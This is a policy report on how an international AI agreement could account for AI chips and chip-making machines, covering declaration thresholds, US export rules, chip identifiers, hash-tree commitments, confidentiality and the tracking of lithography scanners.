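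Two weeks' advance notice seems workable for large shipments, since a million chips in batches of 1,000 would need 1,000 notices. Repairs would be a nuisance. If 5 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, the operator would replace about 14 a day and have to request every replacement two weeks ahead. A sensible exception would let approved repairers swap chips immediately and report the identifiers at the end of each week.

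Baker adds a minimum holding period, adapted from an IAEA practice. Without it, an operator who could not show inspectors a chip could claim it had been shipped out that morning. If every chip had to stay for, say, two weeks after arriving, inspectors could pick chips to check from the recent arrivals, knowing they should still be there.

Scher and colleagues also consider staggering the first declarations. Parties might declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.) Inspectors could start with the sites that are easiest to find, but owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them.

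### Which chips would count

Most chips are irrelevant to large-scale AI, and a register that included the chips in every phone and car would be unmanageable. US export controls are a useful test of how to define which chips must be declared, because companies have been disputing and getting round them since 2022.

The controls measure speed in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Chips like this can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but their TPP stays about the same because the number of bits is halved.

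A performance threshold comes closest to what an AI agreement is meant to cover, but a fab can't easily check whether a chip meets it. Many fabs are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and know only part of what the finished product will do. The House Select Committee on China (2026) reports that a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC as if for its own products, then passed them to Huawei, which was under US sanctions. Huawei obtained millions of dies for its AI chips this way in 2023 and 2024. TSMC could have declared every one of those dies and still named the wrong customer.

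In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, introduced a foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. A trusted designer can vouch for the chip's performance. The rule also includes a transistor limit. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis by a former TSMC lawyer and a researcher at the center, puts the limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and when it is exported.

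A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count from its size and the manufacturing process, so it does not have to rely on the customer's word. This suggests that an international register should define what must be declared broadly at the fab, where customers may lie about a die's purpose, and more narrowly after packaging, when someone can test the finished chip.

Today's AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher and colleagues note that this makes them easy to tell from phone chips, but that the distinction may not last because designs change. If HBM were the only test, a designer could keep a chip off the register by using another kind of memory and accepting a slower chip.

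**Data-centre use.** An agreement could cover only chips that makers design or sell for data centres. This would exempt people with gaming computers, but a company could market powerful chips for gaming and sell most of them to data centres. Baker's restriction on where chips may be kept covers "data-center-quality" chips, whatever their makers call them, but Baker thinks parties may need further measures to let individuals own ordinary chips without creating a loophole.

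MIRI's draft tries to avoid the problem by applying its threshold to clusters instead of single chips. A party must declare any group of chips whose combined computing speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers are fast enough, or if they work together over a network. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own a reportable cluster. Training on such a cluster would reach the draft's threshold for monitoring in about a week and its threshold for prohibition in two years.

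Consumer chips are still a problem. Baker and colleagues' estimate of the computing power of high-end gaming processors implies that 49 of them would exceed the limit. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so a gaming café with 49 such processors might have to declare itself. The technical body could exempt cafés, but it would then have to make sure that a data centre full of gaming processors could not use the exemption.

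#### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay slightly below it. A party could put 15 H100s in each of 1,000 buildings and declare none of the 15,000. Under MIRI's draft, parties must not split clusters to avoid the limit and must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. The draft does not require a register of every loose chip, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few of them. There may be few when the agreement starts, but the exemption would make small clusters more attractive.

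The US control on data centres that serve Chinese companies faces the same difficulty. Its limit is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. This stops an operator from avoiding the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings, but it does not obviously stop a customer from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators.

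Customers can also order chips under other companies' names. An earlier US rule, since withdrawn, would have let companies in most countries buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. CSIS pointed out that a buyer that had used up its allowance could ask another company to order more, and that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes chips on. The government would have relied heavily on buyers to report how much of their allowance they had left.

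A register that begins at production is less vulnerable to this, because every chip is recorded before anyone knows who will buy it. The first buyer of a small batch could have only light duties, such as reporting a resale. If one name kept appearing on small orders, or 1,000 small orders went to the same town, inspectors would at least have a reason to investigate.

#### Thresholds that age

The US government had to change its definition after about a year. The October 2022 rules took account of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a designer could slow those links and sell a chip with the same computing speed. In October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the government replaced this test with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to die area. It also required exporters to notify it before shipping chips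 in a "gray zone" below the new limit.

Thresholds become outdated even if nobody tries to evade them. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, the $500,000 cluster in MIRI's draft would cost $125,000 after five years, and many more universities and small companies would own one. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but better algorithms would meanwhile make a cluster of that size more dangerous. The draft makes the technical body responsible for revising the threshold, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

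Each revision of the threshold would disturb the accounts. If the threshold fell, thousands of chips that had legally gone unreported would appear in the stock without matching receipts, and a party could hide secretly made chips among them. One remedy is to register chips somewhat below the threshold from the beginning, with no duties beyond notification, much like the US gray zone. When the threshold changed, inspectors would already have records of where those chips had come from.

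### Proposals for registers

The production-monitoring article in MIRI's draft requires more than ordinary reporting. Inspectors would have to be able to track every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared cluster. If they could not monitor a factory well enough, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could. A factory that closed or switched to other products would remain under monitoring until the technical body had overseen the change.

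The article also regulates trade. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved, while sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement would normally not be. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties would need the consent of both the United States and China, the initial members of the coalition's executive council. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about this equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer. For the same reason, the council could cap how many AI chips the parties make each year.

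They consider the monitoring feasible because few factories are involved. They say the manufacturing process behind most AI chips probably runs in only two or three plants, and that two or three companies dominate HBM production. They acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, which the inspectors would also have to cover.

The draft leaves the definition of a chip factory, the list of production steps and the monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. Its provisions on small clusters are also hard to reconcile with those on production. A research group may keep eight H100s without declaring them, but the production article requires inspectors to track every new chip until it reaches a declared cluster. If the group buys eight new ones, either the tracking never ends or the chips drop out of the accounts. The production register could record the sale and mark the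 chips as privately held.

A single country could start a register without waiting for a treaty. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, evaluated one for the United States before the 2024 election. Manufacturers would register high-end AI chips, and owners would report transfers. Registration looked fairly easy because the government would need to deal with only two or three companies, as Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market.

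Convergence Analysis notes that most other designers keep their chips and rent out access to them, so a register based on vendors' sales would miss these chips. Registering chips when they leave the packaging plant would include them.

Reporting transfers abroad would be harder. The United States has long required its own companies to report transfers of items such as military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but this would cause a dispute with its allies. In an international agreement, each government would collect reports from its own companies. This avoids the jurisdictional problem but relies on governments that may want to hide something.

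### What companies already report

The foundry due diligence rule comes closest to a production declaration. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators" producing "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits"* (2025), a foundry reports each quarter the restricted AI chips it has sold to "authorized" designers. These companies may vouch for their own chips while their applications for full approval are pending or not yet submitted. The report includes the designer's name and address, a form on the foundry's checks, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold.

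The reports are due 30 days after each quarter ends. A foundry that sold chips on 1 May could therefore wait until 30 August to report them, by which time the buyer could have packaged and installed them and trained a model for several weeks. The reports also contain no identifiers for individual chips and no information about where the chips went after the designer received them.

Foundries' reports also omit, or will soon omit, most of the designers that matter, because foundries need not report sales to designers that the government has fully approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, applicants can remain authorised without approval for only 180 days. As more of them gain approval, the reports will cover fewer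 chips. The exemption makes sense for export control, which aims to identify suspicious customers, but a chip account has to include the trustworthy ones too.

For more than a year, it was also unclear whether the foundry rule fully applied. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The House committee's chairman wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2026 that foundries appeared to be complying with the foundry rule, but that some might decide they no longer had to. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that foundries and packaging companies need a licence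 to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

| US measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate (2023) | In force; the government confirmed this in May 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Never enforced; withdrawn on 19 November 2026 |
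| Foundry due diligence rule (January 2025) | In force; tightened on 19 November 2026 |
| Quarterly foundry reports (first due May 2025) | Apparently still in force, though the November rule amended the part of the regulations that contains them |
| Data-centre control and licences for five more countries (November 2026) | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

*The May 2026 confirmation is from the National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026).*

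The November rule also requires exporters to find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns and controls its customers, and to keep evidence of this. Holland & Knight explain that if the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use, so the exporter needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

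These records would help an inspectorate test a declaration, since a foundry's sales, an exporter's reports and a data centre's customer files should be consistent. But the records are spread across companies and licence files, and each covers only the transactions that worry the US government. To build a stock account from them, officials would also have to count sales to approved designers, chips companies make for themselves, and every chip that stays in the United States.

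## Chip identifiers, tamper-evident records and commercial secrecy

A chip register is of little use unless inspectors can be sure that the number they read belongs to that chip and that nobody has altered its entry. Most modern processors already contain a suitable number, and there is an easy way to expose anyone who alters old records. It is harder to persuade companies and armed forces to declare so much about themselves.

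### The number inside the chip

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into a die. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*, manufacturers normally write this number while testing the wafer, before cutting the wafer into dies. They use write-once memory, typically a row of tiny fuses that an electric current can blow permanently. The number encodes the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the test program.

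Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a microcontroller with a 64-bit ID made up of the die's lot, its wafer and its two coordinates on that wafer. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number built in the same way, which users can read but not erase. A simplified ID might be lot 4821, wafer 17, column 6, row 4. Only one die occupied that position, so no other die should have the same number.

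Test equipment reads the ECID electronically through the chip's pins, without opening the package. The chip needs power for this, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain*. Inspectors therefore cannot read the ECIDs of chips in a sealed crate and would have to rely on labels until someone installed the chips.

Labels identify other things, however. Nvidia's manual for its management software lists several identifiers for its graphics processors (GPUs), the category that includes its AI chips:

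| Identifier | What it identifies | Where to find it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECID | One die | Inside the die | A chip may contain several |
| Package barcode | One finished chip | On the package | Someone could replace the marking |
| GPU UUID | One GPU | In software | Matches no label on the board |
| Board serial number | One circuit board | On the board and in software | Several GPUs may share it |
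| Chassis serial number | One server chassis | In software | Stays the same when the chips change |

*The last three rows are from Nvidia; the first two are from Semiconductor Engineering.*

Inspectors who used board serial numbers could therefore count too few chips, and those who used chassis numbers would not notice if an operator swapped the chips inside.

### Do AI chips have these IDs?

The main proposal for using ECIDs to track AI chips partly assumes that the chips have them. In the blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC "in all likelihood" has a unique identifier on every chip and an archive of these identifiers. The post relies on an industry standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, which sets a general format for ECIDs and a way to describe how to program and read them (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). But the existence of a standard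 does not prove that a particular company uses it.

Nvidia's documentation describes a permanent, globally unique identifier for each GPU, the UUID in the table. AMD's GPUs have had a similar ID for several generations. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, it stays the same when someone moves the GPU to another machine. Neither company specifies in these documents that the number contains a lot, wafer or position.

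Leading AI chips have unique electronic identifiers, and they probably also have factory ECIDs, since Semiconductor Engineering reports that digital chips typically do. A register could use either, provided the manufacturer recorded which die received which number. Only TSMC can confirm that it has such records for every AI chip it has made, and inspectors would need the same assurance from Chinese manufacturers.

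ECIDs may also become less common. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the memory that stores them is becoming unreliable in the most advanced processes, and that designers are switching to "physically unclonable functions". These circuits derive an identifier from tiny random differences between chips. One version uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell tends to start up as a 0 or a 1, and together they form a pattern unique to the chip. Intrinsic ID, which sells this technology, claims it can be added to existing chips with suitable memory. That could help with old stock whose factory records are missing.

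An identification number shown on a screen is weak evidence, because the operator controls the computer. Nvidia's recent chips offer stronger evidence because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company fuses a key onto each GPU to verify its identity. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe how this works on the H100. Each GPU has its own secret key, which only a security processor inside the chip can use, and a certificate that links the key to Nvidia. The GPU can sign a report with this key, and anyone with Nvidia's root certificate can check that the signature came from a genuine GPU.

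If inspectors sent the chip a fresh random number to sign, the operator could not replay an old answer. But the answer would not prove where the chip was, because the operator could forward the request over a network to a chip in another building. The check also depends on Nvidia's own certificates, which a Chinese inspector might not trust. When Nvidia repairs a GPU, it sometimes blows further fuses to shut off faulty memory channels, which can make the chip fail its configuration check even though nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors would do better to check the chip's identity separately from its configuration.

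### From dies to packages and servers

A packaging plant receives dies with one set of numbers and ships finished chips with another, so it has to record which dies went into which chip. Packaging plants already do much of this to trace defects. The plant mounts the dies on a base called a substrate. According to Semiconductor Engineering, each substrate has a small dot-matrix code that cameras scan at every stage. At the end, the plant marks the package with a barcode and links that barcode to the substrate's code.

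For the accounts, packaging removes dies from one stock and adds chips to another. Suppose each chip contains two processor dies. A plant receives 2,000 dies and mounts 1,960 of them in 980 packages, of which 950 pass the final test:

| Entry | Dies | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Received | +2,000 | 0 |
| Mounted in packages that passed | −1,900 | +950 |
| Mounted in packages that failed | −60 | 0 |
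| **Stock at the end** | **40** | **950** |

The 60 dies in failed packages would move, with their IDs, to a separate account for rejects. Many may still work, because one bad die or memory stack can ruin a package that also contains a good die.

The parties would have to agree to count chips by package and to list the IDs of the dies in each package. Otherwise, for the same shipment, one party might declare 950 chips by counting packages and another 1,900 by counting dies. The die IDs would also reveal errors that totals cannot, because if the same die is listed in two packages, at least one of the entries is wrong.

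Server makers then need a similar list of the chips in each server. *ICtoken* (2024), a design for tracking chips with digital tokens, identifies each circuit board by the set of chips on it, and each device by a code computed from its boards. Replacing a chip changes the code, which helps to detect substitutions. But a large data centre may replace chips every day, and each replacement would give a server a new identity. A permanent number for each server, with a dated list of the chips inside, would be easier to follow. Operators could compile much of that list automatically, since on some systems Nvidia's software can report the chassis and slot that a GPU occupies.

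### Committing to a record without publishing it

All of these links are entries in a company's database, which an employee or a government could later change. Cankaya worries in particular about insiders helping smugglers. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets, and investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on the company's screens. Someone with similar access might also be able to delete chips from the production records.

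Cankaya therefore proposes that TSMC arrange its chip IDs in a hash tree and publish only the top number, called the root. A hash is a fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but with a good hash function, nobody can recover the data from its fingerprint or find different data with the same fingerprint.

A toy version with four chips shows how the tree works. The rule for combining two numbers is to multiply the first by 31 and the second by 17, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. TSMC first combines each chip's ID with a random secret number. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left:

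| Step | Numbers combined | Fingerprint | If someone changes ID 4103 to 4203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | ID 4101, secret 582 | 436 | 436 |
| Chip 2 | ID 4102, secret 219 | 278 | 278 |
| Chip 3 | ID 4103, secret 946 | 704 | **813** |
| Chip 4 | ID 4104, secret 390 | 256 | 256 |
| Chips 1 and 2 | 436, 278 | 296 | 296 |
| Chips 3 and 4 | 704, 256 | 254 | **642** |
| **Root** | 296, 254 | **533** | **150** |

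TSMC publishes 533. If an employee later changes the third chip's ID, the records give a root of 150, and anyone who compares it with the published number can tell that the records have changed. With this toy rule, someone could easily find another false entry that still gave 533. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share one.

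Suppose inspectors find chip 4103 in a data centre years later and want to check whether it was in the original record. TSMC gives them four numbers: the chip's ID, its secret (946), the fingerprint of chip 4 (256) and the combined fingerprint of chips 1 and 2 (296). The inspectors calculate the chip's own fingerprint (704), then the combined fingerprint of chips 3 and 4 (254), then the root (533), which matches the published one. This confirms that the chip was in the record without revealing the other three IDs.

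If TSMC had instead published a single fingerprint of the whole list, it would have to reveal the whole list to prove that one chip was on it. With a tree, the proof stays short even for very long lists. For a million chips, it needs only about 20 fingerprints besides the chip's own ID and secret.

The random secrets matter because chip IDs are easy to guess. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), another design for tracking chips, recommends storing a hash of the ID instead of the ID itself. This offers little protection if the ID consists of a lot number, a wafer number and a die position. A lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each has only 1,500 possible IDs, and a laptop could instantly hash them all and look for matches. Adding a long random secret to each entry prevents this, but TSMC would then have to keep the secrets safe for as long as anyone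 might need a proof.

Under Cankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without disclosing the batch's size. The same technique already protects public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify secure websites. The proposal would cost TSMC very little. Publishing on a fixed schedule might be better, because the timing of the batches could otherwise help competitors estimate TSMC's output.

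### What a commitment cannot prove

The published root shows that nobody has altered the record since the root was published, but not that the record was true or complete at that time. The root would look normal even if TSMC had left 20,000 chips off the list before calculating it, or if a customer had lied about who would receive the chips, as Sophgo reportedly did when it passed wafers on to Huawei.

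Cankaya considers a false original record "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to keep TSMC's involvement hidden from potential whistleblowers. That seems fair for chips TSMC has already made. The argument is less convincing for chips made once governments start negotiating an agreement, when they would have an obvious motive to leave some out of the records. It hardly applies to a fab controlled by a government that wants to cheat. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to commit to their existing records soon, but future production would still need independent checks.

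A commitment does make omissions riskier. Suppose inspectors find a chip that is missing from the record. If the manufacturer hadn't published a root, it could add the entry afterwards and claim it had always been there. A published root prevents this because the manufacturer can't produce a valid proof for an entry added later, so it has to explain why a chip it made was never on its list.

A root also does not stop anyone from destroying the record. The root would survive, but without the record nobody could use it to prove that any particular chip was on the list. An independent custodian should therefore hold an encrypted copy of the record.

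### What the accounts would give away

Chip accounts would contain information that companies and governments normally protect. A fab's production figures would reveal its yields and capacity, and its shipment records would reveal how much each customer buys. Lists of chip locations would reveal how much computing power the armed forces have, and perhaps where to attack it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect on-site inspections in particular to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. They think a country's willingness to accept such intrusion would depend partly on how much it distrusted the others and how seriously it took the risks from AI.

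The IDs can reveal commercial secrets. If a wafer has room for 60 dies and the register lists 42 from wafer 17, a competitor can infer that about 70 per cent of the dies worked and see which parts of the wafer the failures came from. The manufacturer could avoid this by giving each finished chip a random register number and keeping the link to its ECID private.

But inspectors want to see the same gaps. If 18 dies are missing from wafer 17, they may have failed, or someone may have taken working dies. Hiding the positions from inspectors as well as competitors would remove one of the few ways to tell which happened. As a reasonable compromise, inspectors could examine the link for a few wafers at the fab, while everyone else would see only the random numbers.

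#### Confidentiality rules

The simplest answer to the secrecy objection is to give inspectors all the information and forbid them to share it. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and allows only its governing board and the staff who need the information to see it. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on its premises, so that it doesn't have to send them copies.

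Under this arrangement, inspectors can still balance the accounts, search for duplicates and compare one company's records with another's, but other governments have to accept the inspectorate's conclusions without seeing the evidence. The records could also leak. TSMC could not stop people from photographing its own screens, and an international office holding every chip company's records would be a very attractive target. The rules would also be of little help if the inspectors worked for a rival state, which is one option for an AI agreement, because the rival would then see the records itself.

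#### Totals instead of lists

A party could declare only regional totals, or a range such as 40,000 to 60,000 chips. This protects individual sites and customers quite well, but it makes cheating much easier. With that range, a party could hide up to 20,000 chips. Even if the total were exact, an operator could divert chips and substitute others, because inspectors would have no identifiers to check.

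#### Sealed lists

Baker and colleagues prefer declarations that use technology to preserve confidentiality, though they caution that many verification technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. A fairly simple version could use the hash tree. Each data centre operator would declare how many chips it holds and give inspectors the root of the tree built from its chip list, but keep the list itself. The inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the operator would reveal those entries, prove that they belonged to the list, and produce the chips. If the inspectors checked 44 chips out of 100,000, the operator would disclose 44 entries and keep the other 99,956 private. The operator would have to hand over the root before the inspectors chose, because otherwise it could invent entries to match whatever chips it had.

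Checking a sample of entries from a sealed list is nearly as good as seeing the whole list for testing whether it is correct, but much worse for finding links between lists. An operator could list the same chip at two sites and move it to whichever one the inspectors visited. A computer comparing open lists would find the duplicate immediately, but inspectors working with sealed lists would notice it only if they happened to pick that chip at both sites, or if they visited both sites at once and picked it at the one where it was missing.

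Companies could compare some records without showing their lists to inspectors. A packaging plant and a server maker could each calculate a fingerprint of their record of the same shipment, using the same secret number, and give it to the inspectors. If the fingerprints matched, the records would agree. But one mistyped digit would change the fingerprint completely, so the inspectors could not tell a typing error from 5,000 missing chips. Given how often countries' declarations of chemical trade disagree, the inspectors would probably have to see the underlying records for many shipments.

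#### Military chips

Armed forces may refuse to open even a sample of their records. If the rest of the accounts are accurate, though, they will still show roughly how many chips the military holds. If a country has received 1,000,000 chips and its civilian sites account for 850,000, the other 150,000 are either in military hands or missing. If the government refused to confirm the military total, this gap would look just like a secret stockpile.

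The parties could accept this arrangement under a cap on the number of chips. The government would declare 150,000 military chips, all of which would count against its limit, so inspectors would not need to know where they were. Under a ban on large training runs, the same arrangement would leave a cluster big enough for a banned run in buildings that no inspector could enter.

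## Accounts of chip-making machines

A party that wanted to hide new AI chips year after year would need machines to make them. There are also far fewer machines than chips to count. ASML (2026) reported selling 327 lithography machines in 2025, 27 of them second-hand. The most advanced machines are enormous, and their owners rely on the supplier for repairs and spare parts.

Machines last much longer than chips. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If a party left a machine out of its opening balance, that machine could make unrecorded chips for decades. A complete list of machines, unlike a list of chips, can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips a party could make in future.

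Inspectors have kept accounts of production equipment before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as Baker recounts, the IAEA was to monitor the places where Iran made uranium-enriching centrifuges and where it stored surplus ones. The methods at such sites included counting and numbering items. Iran also had to notify the UN Security Council and get approval before importing many kinds of nuclear equipment. Iran complied with the deal for years before it collapsed. A chip agreement could require similar notice and approval for purchases of lithography scanners and their main parts.

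### How many scanners there are

ASML shipped 44 standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If the company raises capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years, as planned, it could make about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It also sells a few "High-NA" EUV scanners, which print smaller features.

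ASML introduced its main line of EUV scanners in 2013, so the number installed worldwide is probably a few hundred. Sales figures alone can't give an exact count, because they record when ASML booked the revenue and don't show whether the owner has since moved the machine, switched it off or stripped it for parts.

Even a manufacturer's total needs a definition of which machines it counts. ASML's annual report gives 535 "system sales" for 2025, not 327. The other 208 are presumably machines that measure and inspect wafers, which ASML also makes.

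### Which machines to declare

The simplest rule would cover only extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. If Anyone Builds It, a website with notes on a draft treaty, names them as a key input to monitor alongside chip production. But older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners can also make advanced chips, though this takes more work.

The size of the smallest feature a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics:

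**Smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. A standard EUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33. The best DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. If k₁ is 0.3, the smallest feature is about 12 nanometres for the EUV scanner and 43 for the immersion scanner.

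A fab can get round this limit by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another. For a row of closely spaced lines, the first exposure might print every third line, and two more would print the rest. This technique, called multiple patterning, takes more steps and more masks (the templates that hold the pattern), and small misalignments between exposures can ruin the chip.

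A register that left out immersion scanners would miss a proven way of making advanced chips, but including them would add many machines. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV scanners and 45 immersion scanners, plus 59 machines of older types.

Most of those older machines have little to do with AI. In November 2026, for example, a plant in the Chinese province of Liaoning finished installing its second ASML scanner, according to *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The plant will make chips for sensors on small, 8-inch wafers. But a rule that exempted all old technology would also exempt ASML's new XT:260, which the company built for advanced packaging and which uses 365-nanometre light, the longest wavelength in ASML's range.

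A workable rule might require full accounts for EUV scanners, immersion scanners and any scanner at a plant that packages AI chips. Owners of other scanners would only have to register them and report any sale or move.

### One machine from factory to scrap

Suppose ASML builds an EUV scanner with serial number 512. It sells the scanner to a fab, which upgrades it, moves it to a second plant and eventually sells it. The second owner takes it apart. The accounts would record each step, and inspectors could compare the entries with records that companies and governments keep for other reasons:

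| Step | Entry in the accounts | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | ASML adds scanner 512 to its stock | Deliveries of mirrors and other major parts to ASML |
| Shipment | ASML lists the modules in transit | Export licence, customs declarations, carriers' papers |
| Installation | The fab confirms every module and takes over the entry | Acceptance test, invoice, first service log |
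| Upgrade | The fab raises the declared wafers per hour | Upgrade order, engineers' report |
| Relocation | The location changes | Service log, removal contractor's papers |
| Resale | The owner, the holder and usually the location change | Sales contract, customs data, new export licence |
| Dismantling | The scanner leaves the list and its main modules join it | Service log ends, parts sales or auction listings |
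| Destruction | Inspectors witness it and close the entries | Scrap dealer's records, photographs, serial plates |

*An illustrative life cycle.*

A scanner is shipped as modules in many separate loads. If each load had its own entry in the accounts, a party could report one as lost and keep it. The whole scanner should therefore stay on the sender's books, as chips in transit do, until the receiver has confirmed that every module arrived. The most important modules, such as the light source and the projection optics, should have their own serial numbers so that they can be tracked in the accounts after someone takes the scanner apart.

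Export licences and customs data are useful for checking the early entries. However, a licence records what an exporter may ship, so a licence for six scanners does not prove that six arrived. Customs declarations record actual crossings, but the modules of one scanner may appear on many declarations over several weeks, and nobody files a declaration when a scanner moves within a country.

The supplier's service logs are probably the best evidence, because they continue for as long as the supplier maintains the machine. If the fab had secretly moved scanner 512, ASML's engineers would find it missing at their next visit. Purchases of parts provide another check. If each scanner needs one replacement mirror a year, a company that declares 20 scanners but buys 25 mirrors in a year should have to explain the extra five.

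Service visits could confirm where a lithography machine is, but only while the supplier keeps servicing it. Western governments may restrict the servicing of foreign lithography machines in China, as well as their sale. A servicing ban would make the machines harder to run, but it would also end these visits.

### US licences for Korean-owned plants in China

The United States already decides which American machines may go to particular plants in China. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make memory chips in China. The main plants in the current dispute make NAND flash, which stores data, rather than AI processors. But the dispute is about what counts as new capacity, which anyone keeping an account of chip-making machines would also have to decide.

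Until the end of 2025, these plants were "validated end users", so suppliers could ship American equipment to them without separate licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three plants from the list. One was still listed under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had acquired it (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*). A treaty register would need to record changes of ownership faster.

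US officials then proposed a "site license" under which they would approve each plant's supplies annually (Bloomberg Law, *US Mulls Annual China Chip Supply Permits for Samsung, Hynix*, 2025). In December 2025, the US approved shipments of chipmaking tools to Samsung and SK Hynix in China for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). An annual licence is closer to a proper account than a standing permission is, because the company has to state each year what it wants to bring in.

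The arrangement for 2027 was still under negotiation in November 2026. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes two SK Hynix applications for its plant in Dalian. One covers equipment to maintain the plant during 2027, and the other covers machines for an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made. The Commerce Department has said it does not plan to license equipment that expands or upgrades plants in China. SK Hynix argues that filling the room would not be an expansion, because it built the room in 2023. The department had neither approved nor formally refused the cleanroom request, and in early December Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026) still described the department as reluctant.

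SK Hynix counts floor space, while the department is more concerned with output. Output is the better measure for an AI agreement, because a room without machines makes no chips. If the company added 20 machines to the plant's 100, the accounts would show an increase of 20, regardless of when it had built the room.

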